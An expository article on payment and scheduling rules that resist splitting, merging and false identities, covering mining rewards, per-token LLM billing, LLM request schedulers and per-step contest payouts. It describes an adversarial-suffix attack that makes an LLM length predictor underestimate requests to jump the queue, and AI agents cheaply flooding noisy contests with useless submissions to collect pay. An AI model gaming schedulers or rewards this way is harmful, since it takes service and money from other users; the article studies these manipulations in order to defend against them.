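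The proof starts with m accounts that each have one unit of hash rate. Each must get 1/m, because the rule gives identical accounts equal shares. If one miner with h units replaces h of these accounts, it must get exactly h/m. If it got more, the h small accounts would all gain by joining together, and if it got less, the miner would gain by splitting into h accounts. Repeating this step covers every other combination of miners.

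Chen and colleagues also show that one alternative encourages miners to merge and another encourages them to split. Suppose two miners have hash rates of 60 and 40. If rewards are proportional to the squares of the hash rates, the larger miner gets 69%, which falls to 53% if it splits in half. If they are proportional to the square roots, it gets 55%, which rises to 63% if it splits in half.

The designer has more options if the whole pot doesn't have to be paid out. Under a slightly stronger condition against collusion, the possible rules are those that pay out a fraction of the pot that never falls as total work rises, and divide it proportionally. A buyer can therefore combine a flat rate with a budget, by paying $1 per unit until the total reaches 1,000 units and dividing $1,000 proportionally after that. Nobody gains by splitting or merging, and the buyer never pays more than $1,000.

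These results assume that miners care only about their average reward. In practice, a small Bitcoin miner working alone might wait years for a first payment, so most miners join pools, which combine their hash rates and share the rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that if miners dislike risk, no rule that gives each reward to one randomly chosen winner can satisfy the conditions, unless it never pays anyone. If two equal miners merge and share, each can trade a small chance of the whole reward for at least twice the chance of half of it, which people who dislike risk prefer. The problem disappears if the rule divides every reward among the miners instead of holding a lottery. For AI work, this is a reason to pay each operator its share directly instead of drawing one winner at random.

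The theorem covers one block at a time, and miners can also gain by manipulating the order of blocks. In *selfish mining*, a miner hides a block and publishes it later, so that other miners waste effort on a block that won't count. *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting* (Aumayr, Avarikioti et al., 2025) proposes paying for the wasted effort too. Miners record solutions to an easier version of the puzzle, which show how much work each has done. When blocks compete for the same place in the record, the rule divides the reward in proportion to the work behind them. An earlier method, Reward Splitting, divided it equally, so a miner with 30% of the computing power could get half.

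Aumayr and colleagues compared the methods by computing the most profitable attack against each one instead of testing a few known attacks. An attacker needs more than 38% of the computing power to gain from attacking under proportional splitting, compared with 35% under Reward Splitting. With 38% of the power, an attacker gets 38% of the rewards under proportional splitting, 40% under Reward Splitting and more than half under Bitcoin's rule. The formal proof that honest mining is close to optimal applies only when the system's settings are large enough, so the 38% figure is the better guide to normal operation. One live blockchain already uses proportional splitting.

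### Paying for AI output by the token

AI companies usually charge for language models by the token. A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a single character, and a model writes its answer one token at a time. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in many ways, and that only the provider sees which one the model used. If the model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

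In this split, the seller is the operator and the customer can't see the original job. Competition can make the problem worse. A provider that advertises a per-token price 20% below its rival's and reports 25% more tokens earns the same amount per answer while appearing cheaper.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that a provider that charges for text by adding up token prices has an incentive to misreport the tokens unless the price is linear in characters. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a provider whose model had used the cheaper one would gain by reporting the more expensive one. All ways of splitting a text must therefore have the same price. Every character is also a token, so one way is to split the text into single characters, and the price of any text must be the sum of the prices of its characters. A provider that charges this way gains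 nothing by reporting different tokens. Characters may have different prices, but if they must all have the same price, the only such rule is a fixed price per character.

A less drastic remedy is to make providers publish the probability of each token. Many systems pick each token from only the most likely candidates, just enough of them to cover a fraction p of the total probability. A customer could therefore challenge any reported token outside that set. Finding the longest list of tokens that would pass this check is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a dishonest provider can overcharge with any passing list that is longer than the true one. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result would pass, and reports the true tokens if it wouldn't.

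They tested the program on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site. With the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it could overcharge customers by up to 11.2% when p was 0.99, 1.8% when p was 0.95 and 0.28% when p was 0.90. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the check. These figures are probably too high for routine use, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers unusually varied, and the method worked only at such settings. The figures are also not evidence that any provider overcharges this way. However, they apply to providers that are required to publish their probabilities. Without that requirement, a provider could report almost every character as a separate token.

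When providers charge by the character, honest ones earn less on text that has few characters per token, because their computing costs depend on the number of tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest multiplying the old price per token by the average number of tokens per character, which keeps the average profit margin the same. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens, has computing costs of $6 per million tokens, and averages four characters per token. The new price is $2.50 per million characters. An answer with only two characters per token then brings in $5 per million tokens, which is $1 less than the computing costs.

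In their test of the same Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable, depending on the original margin. The answers that lost money had fewer characters per token than average, as answers in languages other than English often do. A provider might respond by giving worse service to the customers who receive such answers. Under the theorem, the provider can charge more per character for scripts that need more tokens, but this wouldn't help with languages that share the English alphabet.

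The customer must also be able to see the text to count its characters. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it even though customers can't count its characters.

### What a flat rate rules out

Several common features of pay schemes are incompatible with a flat rate, and each of them creates a way to gain:

- **Volume discounts.** If a buyer pays $1 per unit for the first 100 units of a job and 80 cents after that, a job of 200 units earns $180. Two jobs of 100 units earn $200.
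- **Minimum payments.** If every job earns at least $20, a job of 40 units at $1 each earns $40. Eight jobs of five units earn $160.
- **Bonuses for small contributors.** If the first ten units from each account earn double, one account with 100 units earns $110. Ten accounts with ten units each earn $200.

Bonuses for large jobs instead reward merging. This may be harmless if larger jobs save the buyer money. For example, if checking each submission costs $5, deducting $5 per submission encourages operators to combine their work, which is what the buyer wants.

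Fixed payments to each participant are another case. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) proposes a reward for people whose computers jointly train a model. Each account gets a base payment plus a bonus that depends on the size of its update, the list of changes it proposes to the model. An operator with n accounts collects n base payments. To deter this, the paper requires a deposit at least as large as the base payment, and its proof counts the deposit as money spent. If the operator later gets the deposit back, the real cost is only the lost interest and any fees, which may be much smaller than the base payment.

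A less obvious problem is that the bonus depends on the update's Euclidean length, and the parts of a split update can have a greater total length than the whole. For example, an operator could split an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, by submitting (3, 0) from one account and (0, 4) from another. The two lengths total 7, so under the printed formula the bonus is 40% larger for the same total update. A flat rate is safe only if splitting the work leaves the total measured quantity unchanged.

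### Padding

A flat rate also does not stop operators from producing more units than the buyer needs, which, unlike splitting, requires no false report or new account. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a price per character still lets providers make their models wordier. If a provider makes the same profit on each character, an answer that is 20% longer earns it about 20% more profit, even if the customer would have preferred the short version.

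Bitcoin avoids this problem to some extent because nobody can produce a convincing record of mining work without spending electricity. An AI agent can produce words and lines of code much more cheaply. If the buyer pays a fixed price per unit, the operator profits from every extra unit that costs less than that to produce, so the buyer's bill has no natural limit.

A fixed pot limits what the buyer pays, but operators still have a reason to pad their output. Suppose n operators share a pot E in proportion to their output, all units are useless to the buyer, and each unit costs k to make. Each operator keeps adding units until the next one would cost more than it brings in. When all of them do this, each makes E(n − 1)/(n²k) units, and together they spend E(n − 1)/n. Three operators competing for $900 would spend $200 each to win $300 each, so two thirds of the pot would go on padding. Cheaper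 production doesn't reduce this waste, because k cancels out of the total. If a unit costs one cent, each operator makes 20,000 units.

Proportional pay therefore works best when the unit is hard to fake or the buyer can check that it is useful. A buyer might count only tests that detect a fault no earlier test detected, or pay for improvements in a measured score rather than for volume. But such checks often make the value of one piece depend on the others. Two tests that detect the same fault are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, so the buyer can no longer price each piece separately.

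## Scheduling jobs on shared computers

On a shared computer, the reward is early service. If an operator splits a job in two, the job is complete only when both pieces have finished.

Suppose one machine runs jobs one at a time, shortest first, which minimises total waiting. Operator A has a job of length 4 and operator B has a job of length 3, so B finishes at time 3 and A at time 7. Their finish times add up to 10. If A instead splits its job into two jobs of length 2, both run before B's. A then finishes at time 4, three units earlier, while B finishes at time 7, four units later, and the total rises to 11.

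### Cash payments between users

One possible remedy is to keep the shortest-first order and have users compensate each other in cash. Suppose each unit of time costs an operator $1, and whenever one job waits for another, the two owners share the cost equally. In the example, A waits 3 units for B, so B pays A $1.50, and A's total cost is $7 − $1.50 = $5.50. If A splits its job, B waits 2 units for each piece, so A pays B $1 per piece. A then finishes at time 4 but has paid $2, so its total cost is $6, which is more than if it had not split the job.

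The scheme fails when A's job has length 8. If A submits the job whole, it finishes at 11 and A receives $1.50, for a cost of $9.50. If A splits it into two jobs of length 4, they still run after B's and the work still finishes at 11, but B owes $1.50 to each of them, so A's cost falls to $8.

The impossibility theorem in *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* means that no other scheme can prevent both manipulations either. The original two jobs are enough to show why:

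| A submits | B submits | A finishes | B finishes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 + 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 + 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Payments between the two operators cancel out, so their combined cost in each row is the sum in the last column. If neither splitting nor merging ever lowers an operator's cost, A's cost must be the same in the first two rows and the same in the last two. B's cost must be the same in the first and third rows, and the same in the second and fourth. The first and last rows together must therefore cost as much as the middle two, but the totals are 20 and 21.

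The paper also considers operators who hand part of a job to someone else. The payment schemes that remove any gain from such transfers between two users essentially form a family with one adjustable parameter, which includes a merge-proof scheme and a split-proof one. No scheme can prevent every profitable transfer among three or more users. Split-proofness, unlike merge-proofness, also conflicts with several simple tests of fairness, presumably because deterring splitting requires charging heavily for short jobs, including those of users who have little work to do.

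### Drawing the order at random

*Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* (Moulin, 2008) shows that, without payments, every deterministic way of ordering jobs is open to splitting, merging or both. For example, under first come, first served, which most language-model services use according to *Equinox* (2025), an operator with one early and one late place in the queue can move all its work into the early one.

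Moulin's solution is to draw the order at random. His Proportional rule picks the job that will run last, with probabilities proportional to length, and then repeats the draw among the remaining jobs. In the example A runs last with probability 4/7 and finishes at 7; otherwise it finishes at 4. Its expected finishing time is

(4/7) × 7 + (3/7) × 4 = 40/7, or about 5.71.

If A submits two jobs of length 2, the chance that one of them runs last is 2/7 + 2/7 = 4/7, in which case A again finishes at 7. If B runs last, A finishes at 4. A's expected finishing time is still 40/7.

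The same reasoning applies to any number of jobs. At each draw, the chance of picking one of A's pieces depends only on their total length, so neither splitting nor merging A's own pieces changes A's chance of meeting any given deadline.

The loss of efficiency is moderate. For two jobs of lengths a and b, the job of length a waits for the other with probability a/(a + b), so its expected wait is ab/(a + b). The other job has the same expected wait, so together they wait 2ab/(a + b). Under shortest-first, their total wait would be the shorter length, and 2ab/(a + b) is always less than twice that. Adding up all pairs gives Moulin's bound that total delay is at most twice the optimum. In the example, the total wait is 3.43 instead of 3. With jobs of length 100 and 1, it is 1.98 instead of 1, so the bound is nearly tight.

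Moulin also proves that the worst expected delay of any job is at most twice the smallest achievable worst delay, and that longer jobs wait longer. Among split-proof rules that draw the order one job at a time in this way, only the Proportional rule has any of these three properties.

The rule keeps A from gaining by splitting its job, but it does much less to protect A's rivals. B's expected finishing time is 4.71 when A submits one job, 5.40 when A submits two pieces and 6 when A submits four, and it approaches 7 as the pieces get smaller. Each small piece will probably run before B's job, while A's own finishing time depends only on its last piece. A's manipulation gain is zero however many pieces it submits, so the rule doesn't discourage A from splitting. AI agents often break their work into many small requests for ordinary reasons, and under this rule they would unintentionally delay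 everyone else. If B also submits tiny pieces, both operators finish close to time 7.

Splitting also benefits A if A can use part of its work early. When A submits one job, the first half is complete after 3.71 units on average. When A submits two jobs, the first is complete after 2.69 units on average.

A random schedule can make users miss deadlines. If B needs its result by time 3, shortest-first always delivers it on time, but the Proportional rule does so only with probability 4/7.

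### Several machines

Splitting jobs can be useful on a cluster, which has many machines. *Queueing and Scheduling Problems with Multiple Servers* (Banerjee and Trudeau, 2026) gives an example with jobs of lengths 1, 2 and 3 on two machines. If each job must stay on one machine, the lowest possible sum of finishing times is 7. It falls to 6 if the jobs can run in pieces of length 1, and to 5 if the pieces can be any size. A rule that deters all splitting would prevent this improvement.

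Moulin's guarantee also fails on two machines. Suppose A has a job of length 4, B has a job of length 3, and each free machine takes the next job in the drawn order. If neither job is split, both start at once, so A finishes at time 4 and B at time 3. If A instead submits two jobs of length 2, there is a 3/7 chance that both run first and A finishes at time 2. A's expected finishing time falls to 3.14 and B's rises to 3.86. The sum is still 7, so the split only moves waiting time from A to B.

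A designer also can't easily repair the theory. With one machine, total waiting is a sum over pairs of jobs, which keeps the calculations above short. Banerjee and Trudeau show that this holds for several machines only if jobs can run in pieces of any size, and conclude that the problem needs new methods.

If the scheduler splits jobs itself, it can get the benefit of splitting without the manipulation. An operator submits one job with its parts marked, and the scheduler spreads the parts over idle machines while treating them as one job in the queue. This works only if operators have no reason to submit the parts separately.

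### Jobs of unknown length

Moulin's rules assume that the server can measure a job's length in advance. The length of a language model's answer is unknown until the model finishes writing it, so some schedulers predict the length from the request and run the shortest predicted answers first. An operator can then get a long request run earlier by making it look short, without splitting it.

Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026), in *Jumping the Line*, tested this on a scheduler called TRAIL, which predicts the length of the answer from the model's internal state as it reads the request. They searched for 20 tokens that would lower the prediction as much as possible when added to the end of a request. The added text lowered predicted lengths by up to 83.4%, while the actual answers shrank much less. In tests with 5 altered and 20 ordinary requests sharing one processor, the altered ones finished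 up to 1.53 times as fast on average. The quality of the answers sometimes suffered. Finding the text required access to the inner workings of both the model and the predictor, which customers of a commercial service normally lack. However, text that worked on one model could also lower predictions on another.

The Proportional rule would have the same weakness. If the server treated A's job as having length 1 instead of 4, A's chance of running last would fall from 4/7 to 1/4, and its expected finishing time from 5.71 to 4.75.

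Dai and colleagues found that grouping predicted lengths into a few broad ranges reduces the attackers' advantage and the delay to others. Broad ranges should also make small splits pointless, although an operator could still gain by cutting a job until its pieces fall into a shorter range.

### Equal shares for clients

A scheduler can count work as it happens instead of predicting it. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the Virtual Token Counter, which adds up the service each client has received and serves the client with the least. When a client returns after a quiet period, the scheduler raises that client's count, so clients can't save up credit while idle.

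Cutting a request in two under one account doesn't change that account's token count, but it can still change the waiting time. *Equinox* reports that clients with equal token totals get different delays depending on whether they send many short requests or a few long ones. The larger weakness is that each account gets its own share. Suppose A has 4 hours of work, B has 3, and the machine divides its time equally between them. B finishes after 6 hours and A after 7. If A runs half its job from a second account, the machine divides its time three ways, and A finishes after 6 hours and B after 7.

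A scheduler that gives clients equal shares over the long run can also delay single requests for a long time. In *Token Latency Fairness*, Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) found that when another client was flooding the server, a light user waited 28 times as long for the first token under the Virtual Token Counter as under their own system, FairInference. FairInference sets each token's deadline by adding a fixed allowance to the time the token would take if the client had its own 1/N of the server, where N is the number of clients.

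This guarantee depends even more directly on the number of accounts. With eight clients, each is entitled to 12.5% of the server. If one operator opens two more accounts, it is entitled to 30% and each other client to 10%. FairInference protects only clients who stay within their share. An operator that uses 25% of the memory through one of eight accounts exceeds its share, but if it splits the same use evenly across three of ten accounts, each uses about 8.3% and all three qualify for protection.

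*Justitia* (2025) schedules whole agents, each with several requests, on a shared server. It runs them one at a time, in the order they would finish under equal sharing. In the example, B would finish at 6 and A at 7, so B runs first and finishes at 3, while A still finishes at 7. Nobody is worse off than under equal sharing. But if A can present its job as two agents of length 2, each would finish at 6 under equal sharing and B at 7. Both of A's agents then run first, and A finishes at 4, as under shortest-first.

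### Counting an agent and its sub-agents together

Recent systems come closest to defending against splitting when they give one share to a whole task. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Duru that does this. Duru counts only root agents, the ones that start a task, and divides each root agent's share among its active sub-agents. With 8 machines and 16 root agents, each task is entitled to half a machine. If a task runs five agents, each is entitled to a tenth of a machine.

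Starting sub-agents therefore doesn't increase a task's share when the server is busy. It can when there are more machines than tasks, because Lee and colleagues cap each agent at one machine, but the extra agents then use capacity their task was already entitled to.

An operator can still start the five agents as separate root agents. That would bring the total to 20 tasks and entitle the operator's five to 2 machines in total instead of half of one. The rule is split-proof only if the server can identify which agents belong together. A company that runs its own cluster can usually do this by requiring every agent to carry the name of the team that started it, but a public service has to rely on accounts.

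Duru also gives priority to the tasks that have fallen furthest behind. It scores each task by dividing the service the task was entitled to by the work the server has completed for it, and the same wait raises the score more for a short task. Suppose two tasks are each entitled to half a machine and each waits 30 seconds before running at full speed. A task with 60 seconds of work ends with a score of 45/60 = 0.75, and one with 6 seconds of work ends with 18/6 = 3. An operator who splits one long task into ten short ones may therefore gain priority as well as extra shares.

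The method can still serve honest users well. In tests with recorded agent workloads, Duru cut the score of the worst-treated 1% of tasks by 44% on average while completing 92% to 127% as much work as the best existing systems. It also does not need to predict how much work remains, so the trick that Dai and colleagues used would not affect it.

### Bidding for an earlier place

Operators also differ in how much a delay harms them, which none of these rules takes into account. In *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), users bid for early places in a batch of requests, and each user pays for the value that its bids take away from others. The charge covers all of a user's requests together, so when the batch is fixed, a user's best strategy is to bid its true value.

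The auction measures delay in queue places, though, and even a long request takes up only one place. Suppose ten other requests each bid $1 to move from the back of the queue to the front, and no requests share any text. An operator that puts two requests ahead of them pays $1.82. If it combines both into one long request, it pays only $1, although the others may wait just as long. If it instead splits the two requests between accounts and bids $5 for each, the total rises to $2.27, because one account also pays for delaying the other. Harris and colleagues chose places over time to keep bidding simple, and left protection against coordinated bidding to future work.

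## Paying for measured progress on a shared problem

A buyer can avoid paying for padding by paying for improvements in a measured score instead of for volume. But dividing the money is difficult when contributors build on each other's work. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study contests in which a sponsor publishes a problem, a program that scores solutions, and a budget. Anyone, human or AI agent, can submit a change to the best solution so far. If the change improves the score, it becomes public at once and everyone can build on it.

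*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest of this kind that began in May 2026. Participants tried to find a design that needed fewer computing resources for one step of a future quantum attack on the signatures that protect Bitcoin. In about eight weeks, more than 100 participants, many of them directing AI agents, produced over 400 accepted submissions.

Paying for such work is hard because new identities cost nothing, anyone can copy the best solution, and no referee decides who deserves the credit.

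### How prizes and bonuses fail

In Zanolini and Le's example, Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4, and Alice then raises it from 4 to 14 in two steps of 5. The table shows what they earn under four common rules, first when everyone is honest and then after one manipulation.

| Rule | Alice, Carol if honest | Manipulation | Alice, Carol afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all: $1,000 for the best solution | $1,000, $0 | A copier adds 0.01 to Alice's solution | $0, $0 |
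| Top two: $600 and $400 for the largest total gains | $600, $400 | Alice uses a different name for each step | $1,000, $0 |
| Raffle: $600 shared equally among names with a total gain of at least 3 | $300, $300 | Alice uses a different name for each step | $400, $200 |
| Bonus: $100 per unit plus $50 per step | $1,100, $450 | Alice cuts one step in two | $1,150, $450 |

Under winner-take-all, the copier collects the whole $1,000 for an improvement of 0.01. With two prizes, Alice's two names each have a gain of 5, and both beat Carol's 4. The raffle splits the money equally instead of drawing a winner, so Alice gets two shares out of three instead of one out of two. The bonus is paid for every piece, with no limit, so cutting one step into ten pieces earns nine extra bonuses, or $450.

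Prizes also have drawbacks when nobody cheats. In *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, Abernethy and Frongillo (2011) criticise the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the company's film recommendations. A 9.9% improvement would have earned nothing, and a 20% improvement would have earned no more than a 10% one. Competitors had good reason to hide their methods, so most of the losers' work was wasted. Two teams finished with the same score, and the one that had submitted 20 minutes earlier won.

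### The per-step rule

The *per-step rule* fixes all four failures. Before the contest, the sponsor publishes a price curve Φ, which assigns a dollar value to every score and never falls as the score rises. A step that raises the best score from y to z earns

Φ(z) − Φ(y).

At $100 per unit, Alice earns $1,000 and Carol earns $400. The names Alice uses don't affect her pay, because the formula contains only scores. A copier who adds 0.01 earns $1, and Alice keeps her $1,000.

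Cutting a step doesn't help either. If Alice stops at an intermediate score w, the two pieces earn

[Φ(w) − Φ(y)] + [Φ(z) − Φ(w)] = Φ(z) − Φ(y).

The value Φ(w) cancels. If the step is split into more pieces, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last values remain. This is called a *telescoping* sum. Merging steps is the same calculation in reverse, so it doesn't help either.

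The price per unit can vary along the curve. The earlier result that only a flat rate resists both splitting and merging applies to rules based only on a job's size, and this rule also uses each step's starting point. Suppose the price is $100 per unit up to a score of 10 and $50 per unit after that. Alice's step from 9 to 14 earns $100 + $200 = $300. If she splits it at 12, the two steps earn $200 and $100, which is the same total. Under a volume discount, each new job starts again at the high price, but a new step on a shared score starts at the price where the last step ended.

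Zanolini and Le prove that no other rule of this type is safe. Their theorem covers rules that pay each step an amount r(y, z), which is never negative, depends only on the scores before and after the step, and stays fixed once the step is accepted. It also assumes that scores are exact and that an improvement of any size counts. Under these conditions:

- A rule resists every split and every merge if and only if it is a per-step rule.
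- The total paid is the rise in Φ from the starting score to the final one. The rule therefore always stays within a budget B if and only if the curve's whole possible rise is at most B.
- No rule of this type rewards false names, and later steps by other operators never reduce what an operator has already earned.

The calculation above proves half of the first statement. For the other half, let Φ(x) be the payment for a single step from the starting score to x. If splits and merges never change the total, then one step from the start to z pays the same as a step to y followed by a step from y to z. So Φ(z) = Φ(y) + r(y, z), and rearranging gives the per-step rule r(y, z) = Φ(z) − Φ(y).

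This second half holds only if every split is possible, which isn't true of every problem. A mathematician who has proved a bound can freely publish a weaker one first. But someone who combines two independent changes, worth 1 and 3, can submit an intermediate score of 1 or 3, but not 2. More rules are safe when fewer splits are possible. The per-step rule's guarantee holds either way.

Very small steps occur in practice. On better.codes, a contest to improve a proved security bound, a proof checker verifies every submission and the scores are exact. One participant made five consecutive improvements of 0.01 bits each, the smallest amount the site displays. The site had no fixed payment per step, so this isn't evidence of gaming. The per-step rule would pay the same for these five steps as for one step of 0.05 bits, while a fixed bonus per step would be paid five times instead of once.

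### Origins in prediction markets

The rule comes from research on forecasting. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed *market scoring rules*, under which anyone may change a single public forecast. After the event, each forecaster receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced.

For example, suppose a forecast's score is $100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The public forecast gives a 50% chance of rain, one person raises it to 70%, and another raises it to 90%. If it rains, the first person earns 100 × ln(0.7/0.5) = $33.65 and the second earns 100 × ln(0.9/0.7) = $25.13. The total is $58.78, the same as for one change from 50% to 90%. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) notes that the total depends only on the first and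 last forecasts, so splitting a change costs the sponsor nothing extra.

If it stays dry, the two forecasters owe $51.08 and $109.86, so they have to deposit money in advance.

Abernethy and Frongillo applied the idea to machine-learning contests. In their design, a sponsor publishes a model, and participants bet on updates to it. When betting closes, the sponsor reveals the test data and pays each participant according to how much their update reduced the model's error on that data. The intermediate errors cancel when the payments are added up, so the sponsor pays in proportion to the total improvement and can scale the payments to fit a budget. Participants put up collateral because a harmful update loses money. Reinforcement learning uses the same cancellation to set training rewards.

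These guarantees assume that other participants' steps stay fixed, so they don't rule out manipulation through timing. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) notes that a forecaster in such a market may misreport to mislead others and profit later. An operator can still choose when to submit, even if exact scores prevent it from overstating its progress.

In an example from Zanolini and Le that pays $1 per unit, an operator has a change worth 5 units alone. It conflicts with one rival's change, which lowers their combined value by 3, and complements a second rival's change, which adds 2. Whoever submits second in each pair bears the loss or collects the gain. The operator earns $5 by submitting before both rivals and 5 − 3 + 2 = $4 by submitting after both. But if it can split the change, it can submit the conflicting part before the rivals and the complementary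 part after them, and earn $7. That is $2 more than it earns by submitting the whole change first, and the $2 comes out of the second rival's pay. This is probably hard to do on purpose, since the operator has to know what its rivals are about to submit.

The per-step rule also pays nothing extra for earlier work that made later gains possible.

### Replaying a $20,000 contest

Zanolini and Le tested the rules on the records of a real contest, the Quantum-Safe Bitcoin challenge of September and October 2026. Participants competed to speed up a search program that helps protect Bitcoin transactions from quantum computers. The organisers offered $20,000 in three parts:

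- $1,000, $600 and $400 for the three largest total gains in the first week
- $6,000, $3,600 and $2,400 for the three largest total gains in the next two weeks
- $6,000 shared equally among everyone who improved the score by at least 3% over the whole contest

The contest had two tracks, and Zanolini and Le could recover the record of only one. That record contains 44 accepted steps by 27 participants, 24 of whom were eligible for prizes. Zanolini and Le applied the whole $20,000 to this track and calculated how much participants could have gained by presenting the same work differently.

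| Rule | Largest gain from false names | Largest gain from two people sharing a name | Largest gain from cutting a step | Pay for copying the best and adding the smallest real step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published prizes | $4,167 | $3,286 | $0 | $0 |
| Per-step rule | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2.48 |
| Winner-take-all | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| $487.80 per step | $0 | $0 | $488 | $487.80 |

The winner of the second period could have won both first and second prize by splitting its steps between two names, raising its prize money from $6,000 to $9,600. The largest gain, $4,167, required three names and included extra shares of the $6,000 pool.

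Under the published prizes, the copier in the last column receives nothing, but only because its improvement is smaller than the threshold of 3% of the starting score. The score had risen about sevenfold by the end, so that threshold was only 0.42% of the final score. A copier who added that much would have received $315.79, all of it from the others who shared the pool.

The per-step rule's first three zeros follow from the theorem. The replay adds how large the gains could have been under the published prizes, given real results. It doesn't show that anyone used false names, or that the platform would have failed to catch them. The participant who led this track came second in the official ranking, which combined both tracks. The replay also assumes that people would have done the same work under every rule, which is unlikely because different rules reward different kinds of effort.

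### Choosing the price curve

Every price curve resists splitting, but the choice of curve greatly affects who gets the money. The clearest example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and August 2026, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to about 40 seconds. The speedrun has no payment rule, so Zanolini and Le calculated how two price curves would have divided a budget among its 91 steps. A fixed price per second saved would have given the first ten steps 85% of the money, while a price based on the logarithm of the time, which pays the same for every 1% reduction in the time, would have given them 43%.

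With a budget of $10,000, the third record, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, would have earned about $1,460 under the first curve and $550 under the second. Cutting 0.24 seconds from a 40-second time would earn about 90 cents under the first curve and $14 under the second.

If the sponsor wants equal percentage improvements to earn equal pay, the logarithmic curve is the only choice. But a 1% improvement may be much harder to find late in a contest than early on, and the theorem doesn't address whether the sponsor should pay more for it then. Unless the sponsor sets a target score or a cap, the logarithmic curve also has no upper limit, so no budget is certain to be enough.

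The Quantum-Safe Bitcoin organisers thought that early entrants could make large gains just by being first, and reset the baseline after the first week. A per-step rule that kept their budgets for the two periods would have paid about 15 times as much per unit of late progress as per unit of early progress. Six people who made ten late steps between them would have received $18,000 of the $20,000. A price that jumps on a known date also gives operators a reason to hold back improvements until then. A payment curve based only on the score avoids that incentive, but can't guarantee that early and late entrants get similar amounts.

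### When scores are noisy

The theorem assumes that a solution gets the same score every time, but many scores vary from run to run. For example, a trained model's score varies because training starts from random values. A change that does nothing may then look like an improvement.

To see how often this happens, Zanolini and Le trained a language model with 50 million parameters for five minutes per run and measured its prediction error in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. They renamed one variable in the training code, which does not affect the computation, and compared single runs of the renamed code with single runs of the original. The renamed code scored better in 8 of 20 comparisons. At $100 per thousandth of a bit, those apparent gains would have earned $8,480.

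More careful checks help. When Zanolini and Le averaged three runs on each side of the comparison and required a gain of at least 0.0309, the renamed code failed all six times. But even a strict check sometimes accepts a useless change, so an operator can keep submitting them until one passes.

Suppose the measured gain of a useless change is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, and the rule pays λ dollars per unit whenever the gain is positive. Half the attempts earn nothing and the other half earn something, so the operator earns an average of λs/√(2π), or about 0.4λs, per attempt. A hundred attempts earn a hundred times as much on average, and an AI agent can make them with little supervision. Splitting a real improvement into pieces also raises the expected payment, because each piece gets its own chance of a lucky score. The payments for the pieces no longer add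 up to the payment for the whole improvement, since the rule measures each piece separately and ignores negative results.

Zanolini and Le prove that if payments are never negative and the noise is normally distributed, any rule that pays useless changes nothing on average must also pay real improvements nothing. With this kind of noise, a useless change can produce any set of scores that a real improvement can, although some of them are very unlikely. A rule that pays for a range of scores a real improvement might get will therefore sometimes pay for a useless change. No negative payments offset this, so the average pay for useless changes is positive. The proof doesn't apply if the noise has a known maximum size, because a large enough gain would then have to be real.

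Selection causes a further error, because a change that passes the check has probably been lucky, and the scores that got it accepted overstate its true gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this error in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. When the test had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on questions the process had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average error in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

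A payment rule can use the same remedy by accepting a change based on one set of runs and paying for the gain measured on a fresh set. This removes the overstatement caused by selection, but the rule can still pay for luck, because a useless change that has been accepted still has an even chance of a positive result on the fresh runs.

### Charging for each attempt

Since payments that are never negative always reward luck, the sponsor has to take some money back. Zanolini and Le propose charging a fee for every submission, accepted or not, and adding it to the pot. The fee should be at least what a useless change earns on average:

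b = p₀ × λ × s/√(2π).

Here p₀ is the chance that a useless change passes the acceptance check, λ is the price per unit, and s is the standard deviation of the gain measured on fresh runs.

In the simulated contest, a single run has a standard deviation of 37.9 units. Each measurement compares two averages of three runs, so its standard deviation is s = 37.9 × √(2/3) = 30.9. A useless change has a 15.9% chance of passing the check. If it passes, it earns about $388.50 on average at the price of $31.47 per unit, so the average payment for submitting a useless change is b = $61.78. If the sponsor based payment on the same runs that decided acceptance, the fee would have to be about $236.

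The simulated contest had a budget of $20,000 and 20 honest participants, who submitted two changes each. Zanolini and Le then added an operator who submitted 100 copies of the current best solution. The table shows how much this operator took on average with the best of eight strategies for timing and identities.

| Payment rule | Average taken with 100 useless changes |
|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | $20,000 |
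| Top three prizes | $16,476 |
| Raffle | $11,888 |
| Bonus per step, up to the budget | $11,087 |
| Per-step rule, paid on the deciding runs | $16,707 |
| Per-step rule, paid on fresh runs | $6,172 |
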